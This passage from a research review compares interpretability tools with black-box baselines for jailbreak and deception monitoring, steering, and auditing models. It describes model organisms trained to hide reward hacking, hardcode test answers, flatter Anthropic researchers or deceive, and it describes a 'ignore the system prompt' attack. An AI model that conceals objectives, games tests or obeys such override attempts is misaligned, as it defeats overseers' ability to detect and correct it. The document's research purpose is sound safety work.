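| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 70.5 |
| New AI-written jailbreaks missed | 20.7 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 47.6 |
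| Weighted total | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

The weighted total counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all real requests are harmless. The prompted models did slightly better than every probe on this measure, although the paper's text claims that one probe design beat all the prompted models. The results are uncertain enough that the order could change. They show more clearly that the probe and the prompted models fail on different kinds of attack, and that the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

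The simple probe did much worse, so the probe's design matters a great deal here. The researchers left very long prompts out of the training data because they found that adding them made training 22 times more expensive.

### Using a probe as the first of two checks

If a probe is about as accurate as a language model and uses far less compute, it can screen every request and pass only the suspicious ones to the language model. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A probe with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 90 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. More than 99% of its flags are wrong, so blocking every flagged request would be a poor policy. But if only the flagged requests go to the language model, it reads 10,089 requests instead of 1,000,000, about 99% fewer.

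The ten harmful requests that the probe missed never reach the classifier, which caps the system's recall at 90%. Suppose the classifier has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. On its own, it would catch 95 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. After the probe, it would catch about 86 and wrongly flag about 10. In practice, the reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller, because a harmless request that one monitor wrongly flags is more likely to be flagged by the other. Lowering the probe's threshold would raise the cap on recall but send more requests to the classifier.

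The probe is useful in this example because it costs little to run. If the probe costs p per request, the classifier costs c, and the classifier runs only on the share q of requests that the probe flags, then the average cost per request is p + qc. Since p is close to zero, this is about qc.

Anthropic's results follow this formula closely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first system, which used only text classifiers to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues later built a two-stage system that also used only text. The first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the system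 averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of them in the first stage. When a probe replaced the first classifier, it passed on 5.5% of the traffic, which reduced the average to about 0.055 units. This eightfold reduction matches the figure the researchers report. Compared with using a single large text classifier on all traffic, the reduction is about 40-fold.

The improvement in safety is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe, and five in 569,000 against the two-stage text system. At the text system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 50% chance of finding at most one. The system with the probe refused 0.05% of real traffic. This is far below the first system's 0.38 points but slightly above the two-stage text system's 0.036%, so the probe doesn't explain the drop in refusals.

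One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that probes can add information as well as save money. Averaging the probe's scores with those of a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped more jailbreaks than averaging the Haiku classifier's scores with those of a second text classifier. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the second text classifier's did. But the probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier. A fair test of the activations would include a text classifier based on Sonnet 4. Anthropic had already trained one and used it to label the probe's examples.

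Google DeepMind's two-stage design relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to a prompted model. The design had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. McKenzie and colleagues also found that a probe combined with a language model performed better than either alone at the same cost, even when the language model was weaker than the probe.

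Probes are already in commercial use. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their findings had informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic ran its two-stage system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, recording what the system would have done. Fomin cites a 2025 report by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on using SAE probes in production with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information.

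Neither Google's nor Anthropic's main comparison includes a small classifier based on sentence embeddings. Such a classifier uses more compute than a probe but far less than a language model with billions of parameters, and in tests by Mishra and colleagues it was about as accurate as the probes. It would be the obvious alternative for a developer who wants a first check that uses little compute. Any of these detectors may do worse against attackers who adapt to it.

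### Lies and invented facts

A harmful request usually contains some sign of its purpose, but a statement like "She was born in 1931" reads the same whether it is correct, mistaken or a lie. Activations could therefore have a greater advantage over text alone in detecting false statements, if they encode the model's uncertainty or information it left out of its answer.

The labels are harder to get, especially for lies. An annotator can label an invented fact by checking reliable sources, but labeling a lie also requires establishing that the model had the correct information and gave a false answer anyway. Asking the same question in a neutral setting helps, but changing the prompt can itself change the answer. Researchers therefore often instruct models to lie. The deceptive examples then differ from the honest ones in their instructions as well as their truthfulness, so a probe may learn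 to detect the instruction to lie or a style of role-play.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on examples of this kind. They tested the probes in situations where Llama 3.3 70B deceived without such a direct instruction, for example by hiding insider trading. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99% of the flags would again be false alarms. Smith and colleagues note that Apollo also tried SAE probes on deception and found that linear probes did better.

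The main baseline for deception probes is a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the reply is deceptive. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compared such a monitor with one that also received the probe's scores for each token. The scores improved detection only slightly. Because both monitors had the same text, the comparison is a good measure of what the probe adds. Asking the model whether it lied takes less compute, but the motive or instruction behind the lie may also affect its answer.

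A common black-box method for detecting invented facts is to ask the model the same question several times. A model that has learned a person's birth year should keep giving it, while one that is guessing will tend to give different years. *Semantic entropy* measures this variation by grouping answers with the same meaning and computing −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten answers spread evenly over five years have an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61. The method needs many extra answers, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

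In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They got their labels by having a language model with web search check each item in the training texts. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples the model repeatedly and needs much more computation. The checker with web search is also a black-box method, but the probe can't outscore it in this comparison because the checker's verdicts serve as the correct answers. The probe's advantages over the checker are that it needs less computation and can flag an invented name while the model is still writing.

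## Changing behaviour by steering

Steering can change many properties of a model's answers besides refusal, such as how formal or flattering they are. The baselines are a written instruction, an instruction with worked examples, and fine-tuning on the same examples that would otherwise be used to compute the steering vector.

### Making the vector and setting its strength

Most steering vectors, like the refusal direction, are the difference between two average activations. To make a model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers compare replies that mention the bridge with replies that don't. The best contrasts pair replies to the same instruction, which keeps most other differences out of the vector. Some methods instead use the main direction of variation among the paired differences, or the weights of a linear probe. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test for steering, searches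 over layers and steering strengths for each model to balance the size of the effect against the coherence of the text.

Steering too strongly ruins the text. For example, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplify an SAE feature related to hair while a Gemma 2 model continues the words "She saw". With weak amplification, the model writes about a woman in the distance, as it would have without steering. With moderate amplification, it writes about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. With strong amplification, it repeats the word "hair" over and over.

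A likely reason is that steering adds the same vector at every position, which makes the activations for different words more alike. Suppose the activations for two words each have length 100 and are perpendicular to each other and to the steering vector. Adding a steering vector of length 300 to both raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.9. Later layers rescale activations before using them, so they receive mostly the added vector and little of what distinguished the two words.

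*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring both how often an intervention has its intended effect and how much it reduces the text's coherence, with prompting as a baseline. Methods based on the logit lens did better than SAEs and probes at simple, concrete changes, but success varied across features and models. Interventions on internals often made the text less coherent and did worse overall than prompting.

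### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with alternatives on a much wider range of concepts. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, and a typical one is "terms related to apple trees".

For each concept, the researchers built a training set of 144 examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included the concept, and the other 72 were the Gemma model's ordinary replies to different instructions. A vector computed from these two groups therefore also captures differences between GPT-4o-mini's writing and Gemma's, which probably handicaps the simplest steering method.

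For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction from the concept's description, and the researchers placed it before each test question. They also tested three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, LoRA trains small matrices and adds them to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. LoReFT changes the model's internals, but like the other two methods, it doesn't require any findings about them.

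A language model judged each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it related to the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent reply that mentions the concept prominently but only loosely follows the instruction gets 2 for fluency, 2 for the concept and 1 for the instruction, for an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An average near 1 can therefore mean that half the replies are nearly perfect and the other half score 0.

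For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported its score on the other five. The last column of the table shows results from a separate test, in which each method had to detect whether a passage contained the concept.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection (mean AUC) |
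|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
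| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting performed best on average, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method that came close was ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper, which trains one vector to both detect and produce the concept. It was competitive on the 2B model, but prompting improved greatly on the 9B model and ReFT-r1 did not.

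Prompting outperformed the steering methods, even though the steering methods had 144 examples and a choice of 14 strengths for each concept, while the prompts were written from a short description and had one attempt at each instruction. The benchmark doesn't measure how much better a prompt would do if it included some of those examples.

The ranking for detection is quite different. Difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 came first, with no statistically significant difference between them. The probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods, so a direction that detects a property well may be poor at producing it. Similarly, choosing SAE features with labelled data raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Word counting came close to the top detection scores, at 0.914, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical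 quirks in text written by language models.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench's concepts are often fine-grained and that its test instructions aren't designed for them. Mentioning apple trees in an answer about tax returns is an odd task, and success at it may be weak evidence that a method can change a model's tone or honesty.

### Better features and better training

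Several groups replied that AxBench had not tested steering at its best. Arad and colleagues argued that it had used the wrong SAE features. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but amplifying a feature that responds to a word may not make the model write that word. Arad and colleagues therefore gave each feature an *output score*. They amplified the feature while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely the words associated with the feature became.

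They repeated the AxBench test on the 9B model using only features that passed this check. With the strictest threshold, the SAE score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Better selection explains only part of the increase, because their rerun with no selection already scored 0.293 and 0.387. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rest. AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature discards its concept, and the filtered averages cover fewer concepts than the other methods' scores. The filtered scores are still only about half the prompting score.

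In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic. They matched each tag to the feature that best predicted it, then steered Gemma-2-9B with the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but LoRA was tested on AxBench's own concepts, which were harder than the tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, and it still outperformed the SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and think it is more useful for research than for production. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

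Another response was to train the vectors better. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on AxBench, developed a method called RePS in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. It uses pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the first reply more likely than the second, and removing its direction from the activations makes the second more likely than the first. Ordinary training only makes the reply with the concept more likely. The next table gives overall AxBench scores, using layer 10 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model.

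| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, ordinary training | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

RePS beat prompting on the smallest model, but prompting led on all the larger ones. The Gemma 3 scores aren't directly comparable with the Gemma 2 scores, because the researchers used 100 concepts and allowed longer replies for Gemma 3. The simple vector did much better than LoRA and LoReFT on the larger models, which makes it a serious alternative to fine-tuning. The researchers caution that a longer search for training settings might have helped LoRA and LoReFT.

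*HyperSteer* (2025) trains a separate network that reads a description of the desired behaviour and produces a steering vector for it. Its best version performed nearly as well as prompting on descriptions it had seen in training.

### Closing the gap in 2026

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) observed that prompting, like steering, works by changing a model's activations. They had a model write a reply with a steering prompt, then ran the same reply through the model without the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering makes the same change at every token.

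Their method imitates the prompt by letting the activation determine how much of the vector to add:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here h is the activation, z is the steering vector and α is the overall strength. The weights w and the constant b are learned. If w · h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, the method adds 3αz at the first token and nothing at the second. One version, A-PSR, does this at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

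*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, also found that A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. But the study measured side effects too, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. In both models, no steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without doing more damage on the average of 11 such measures.

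The table gives some of their results for the 2B model, mostly over 50 concepts. The first three columns show changes from the unsteered model with English instructions, on the judge's scale of 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the overall score remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
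|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed instruction naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Some loss of relevance is unavoidable, since a reply to a question about tax returns becomes less relevant as more of it is about apple trees. A-PSR's larger loss partly reflects its larger gain. That doesn't explain the result for difference in means, which lost more relevance than the written prompt for a third of the gain. It did poorly even though one model wrote both replies to each instruction, which made the data cleaner than AxBench's.

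A fixed prompt that only named the concept reduced relevance as much as LoRA did and was less effective. So prompting's advantage in this test depends on having a person or a model write a good prompt for each concept.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about side effects by requiring minimum ratings for fluency and relevance on AxBench. When the minimum was set above 1.2 out of 2, the measured benefit of steering fell sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest effects.

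As of October 2026, the best steering methods can match or beat a prompt at inserting a concept into a small model's replies, but they do more damage to the rest of its behaviour. A-PSR is also trained on replies that the model generated with a steering prompt, so somebody has to find a prompt that works first. After training, that prompt no longer has to be included in each input, but the saving is modest because AxBench-style prompts average 93 tokens, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026).

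### When the behaviour is hard to put into words

Every AxBench concept is a phrase that a prompt can repeat. Prompts should work less well when the model doesn't recognise the behaviour in itself, or when mentioning the behaviour makes it worse. For example, telling a model that it isn't being tested might make it more suspicious, which is one reason to steer against evaluation awareness instead.

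Hiring provides the best evidence of such a case. Earlier studies suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove racial and gender bias when language models screened job applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three open ones (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 and Mistral-24B).

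With these details, the anti-bias prompts failed, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between racial groups or between men and women.

Karvonen and Marks then used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in the activations that represented race and gender, and neutralised those directions. One way to neutralise a direction is to give every applicant's activations the same value along it, so that later layers can't use it to tell the groups apart. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them, while largely preserving the model's performance. It also worked in the realistic settings where the prompts had failed, although the artificial dataset didn't contain such settings.

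This task has a practical goal unrelated to interpretability, and the internal method beat the remedy people would normally try first. Other methods could still do as well. An employer could remove names and pronouns from applications before the model reads them, although a college or club may still suggest an applicant's race or gender. A developer could also fine-tune the model to give the same answer to pairs of applications that differ only in those details. An employer who uses a commercial model through its text interface can't edit the model's activations.

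The task also suits an internal edit because the aim is to remove an influence, so the natural point to stop is when that influence is gone. Adding a concept requires finding a strength that is neither too weak nor too strong.

### When users try to override the prompt

Users can contradict a system prompt in their messages, but they can't switch off a vector that the developer adds to the model's activations. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this advantage with 20 rules similar to those in ordinary system prompts. Each rule prohibited a behaviour, and the user's message told the model to ignore the system prompt. The researchers compared a written prohibition with a RePS vector applied in reverse. They again scored responses from 0 to 2, combining obedience to the rule, relevance and fluency.

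On Gemma 3 12B, the prohibition scored 0.43 when it came before the user's message and 0.17 when it came after, compared with 0.87 for the vector. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.28, 0.14 and 0.73, in the same order. The researchers found that larger models were more vulnerable to this attack because they also followed the user's instructions better. Without an attack, prompting suppressed AxBench concepts better than the vector did, scoring 1.30 against 1.04 on the 12B model.

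Another attack fills the prompt with many examples of the model breaking the rule. Against this attack, the vector did much better than a prohibition placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. Prohibitions placed after the message were prone to leak into the reply, which matters if the developer wants to keep them secret.

Neither experiment included fine-tuning the model to obey the rules under attack. The researchers scored obedience to these particular rules with a program, so a simple black-box alternative would be to run that program on each reply and ask the model to try again whenever it broke a rule.

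### When the strength has to be adjusted

Users can set the strength of a steering vector with a number, whereas in a prompt they can only describe it with words such as "slightly" and "very". This could be useful for personality traits, where a user may want a little more warmth without constant enthusiasm.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for such traits. Starting from a plain-language description of a trait, they have the model answer questions under system prompts that encourage the trait and others that suppress it. The vector is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, suggests subtracting a persona vector instead of retraining the model when fine-tuning has given it an unwanted trait. It also describes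 later work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality trait, and combined them to control several traits at once.

The obvious baseline for a steering vector is the system prompt used to make it. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) notes that in earlier work, vectors derived from instructions had a weaker effect than the instructions themselves. Heyman and Vandeputte list the original persona vector study among those in which steering struggled to outperform prompting. They report that their own method compares favourably with prompting, including on personas.

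These comparisons mostly measure how strongly a method can express a trait, but an adjustable vector's advantage should be control over the degree. A better test would aim for five levels of warmth, once with five written prompts and once with five steering strengths, and compare how closely readers' ratings match the intended levels. The vector might still do no better than the prompts, because the right strength varies between concepts and models, and a small increase can take the output from no effect to repeated words, as in the example with hair.

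Steering at low strength limits the damage. Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew with the effect on the steered concept, and that some weak interventions improved performance on unrelated tests. The improvement disappeared or reversed when they steered in the opposite direction, so it came from the particular vector rather than from just any small disturbance. A user who wants only a slight change could therefore find steering acceptable, but would still need to test the model's other abilities at the chosen strength.

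## Finding hidden behaviours in an audit

Probes and steering vectors are built for a property chosen in advance, such as harmfulness or warmth, but an auditor has to work out which property to look for. A model might flatter its users, favour one country's interests in policy discussions or cheat on programming tests, and it may deny this when asked.

To test auditors, researchers train *model organisms*, which are models with a trait they chose. They usually also train the model not to admit to the trait, since otherwise one question could end the audit. In an *auditing game*, the auditor investigates the model and names the trait, and the researchers check the answer. The auditor can be a person or an AI agent, a language model that uses tools and decides its own next steps. An agent can play the same game hundreds of times, starting fresh each time, whereas a person can't play again after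 learning the answer.

### The auditor's tools

An SAE gives the auditor a list of the features active on chosen prompts. If features about government regulation are active while the model answers a general question about its goals, the auditor has a topic to ask about. An auditor with the model from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one version's activations from the other's and try to interpret the difference. Researchers have also trained language models to take an activation as input and describe it in words.

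The main alternative to interpretability is talking to the model. Besides asking questions, the auditor can prefill the start of the reply, have the model write the user's next message, or drop the chat format and let the model continue raw text. These three methods may expose something the model has learned to conceal when it replies as the assistant. A helper model can write a hundred varied prompts for any of these methods. Someone with access to the training data can also search it for the behaviour without using activations, but outsiders rarely have the data.

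### An auditing game with human and AI players

In an early auditing game in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was *reward hacking*, which means earning high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered.

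Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that played the same game many times. It could talk to the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

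Running more agents helps only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but the agents that failed would report wrong answers too.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the auditing game. Data search ignores the model's internals, so the game is evidence for a baseline method as well as for interpretability. The game involved only one model, and Anthropic warns that it used the same game to develop and test the agent.

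### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

The strongest result for internals came from Minder, Dumas and colleagues in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025). They studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had been trained on harmful advice such as risky financial tips, six had learned to hint at a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

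The method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 web texts, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, it computes the average difference at the middle layer:

δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning)

Suppose activations hold two numbers, and fine-tuning changed them by (1, 2), (−2, 2) and (1, 2) on three texts. The average change is (0, 2). The changes to the first number depended on the text and cancel out, leaving the change to the second number, which occurs regardless of the text.

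Minder and colleagues interpreted δ by converting it into likely words and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary prompts. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When they added δ and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk to increase returns.

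They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models. A comparison agent could ask more questions but saw only ordinary answers. A language model then graded each agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
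|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the differences did much better than the baseline with a tenth as many questions. But the baseline relied on simple prompting. Most of these models were trained on documents, so a natural black-box test is to have them continue raw text, which can bring out more text like those documents. AuditBench later found this test very effective on document-trained models, so the weak baseline probably explains part of the gap.

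The bigger problem is that the trace may result from how these models were fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues think it is a form of overfitting. The fine-tuning examples all shared a subject, so a model could predict them better by representing that subject constantly. When they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values, predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, while predictions of unrelated text improved in two of the three models tested.

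Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. With equal amounts of each, no agent scored above 2 on average. In one small Llama model, adding a tenth as much unrelated text reduced the trace to the baseline, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic substitutes for models with broader training. Their method could still help check a third party's fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning was narrow and the original model is available.

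### AuditBench

AuditBench compares many more tools on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on, and a third writes code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers.

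Each model learned its behaviour either from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Each then went through one of two kinds of concealment training. The weaker kind fine-tuned the model on replies from which another model had removed any confession. The stronger kind, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The 14 behaviours, two ways of learning them and two kinds of concealment give 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before concealment training, models that had learned from conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models that had learned from documents confessed on 51%. After KTO, the figures were about 1% and 2%.

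The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a language model judged that any of the guesses matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers tested 13 tool configurations, with 16 runs for each model and configuration, or 11,648 runs in total. Every agent could use ordinary conversation, and 12 of the configurations added one more tool:

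- Three added prefilling, writing the user's messages or continuing raw text, which the agent had to operate itself.
- Three added the same methods with a helper model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and could follow a hint from the agent.
- One added results from Petri, a separate auditing agent that holds long test conversations.
- Five used internals: SAE features, the logit lens, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) and two steering vectors. One vector came from honest and dishonest replies, the other from prefills that encourage confession.

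| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text, user messages or prefilling, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

All three tools with a helper did better than any white-box tool. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the success rate was 40.2% with conversation alone, an average of 46.9% with the five white-box tools, and 86.6% with continuing raw text with a helper. The white-box average would be about 51% without honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than conversation alone. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training, white-box tools made almost no difference. After KTO, the white-box tools did worse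 than conversation alone, by 3.5 points on the document models and 3.8 points on the conversation models.

The black-box tools also had trouble with the hardest targets. On models trained on conversations and put through KTO, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 made the agent worse. Raw text succeeded partly because models were trained on documents, just as the activation traces came from narrow fine-tuning, so an auditor of a real model can't rely on either.

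White-box tools did well in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight with SAE features, which pointed to AI governance. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised only Anthropic researchers. When a helper prompted this model to write user messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

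This comparison favours the black-box tools in one respect. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always used the same 50 generic prompts, while the helper could write 100 new prompts in each call to test whatever the agent suspected. The limit on the agent's own writing didn't include the helper's work. A closer comparison would also let the agent choose the prompts for its SAE. However, most white-box tools also failed in the Pando experiment, where every auditor got the same ten decisions.

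### Why useful evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations for it.

Agents underused good tools. Agents without a helper never tried continuing raw text in two thirds of the runs where they could. For the behaviours in document-trained models that the helper version reliably brought out, agents without a helper succeeded in only about 15% of runs. When agents could prefill replies, they often chose an opening the model would probably have written anyway.

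Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only talk to the model, and half of the agents with summaries used those questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

Agents also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcoded test answers, the SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Agents made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence. For the model that grew more peppy, Petri's summaries described the behaviour directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

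The gap makes it harder to judge the tools by the agent's results. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. A better agent might make more use of SAE features, but it might also write varied prompts without a helper, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of tool would gain more.

### Descriptions of activations in words

An SAE feature comes with a short label that the auditor has to interpret, whereas an activation oracle answers questions in ordinary language. Researchers train the oracle on questions about activations, using questions they already know the answers to, for example because they wrote the instructions the model was reading. The auditor then inserts an activation from the audited model into the oracle and asks a question, such as what the secret word is.

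*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that requires no question. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two copies of the audited model. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other turns z back into an activation ĥ. Both copies first learn from summaries written by another model, because otherwise the descriptions come out as nonsense. Further training then minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ.

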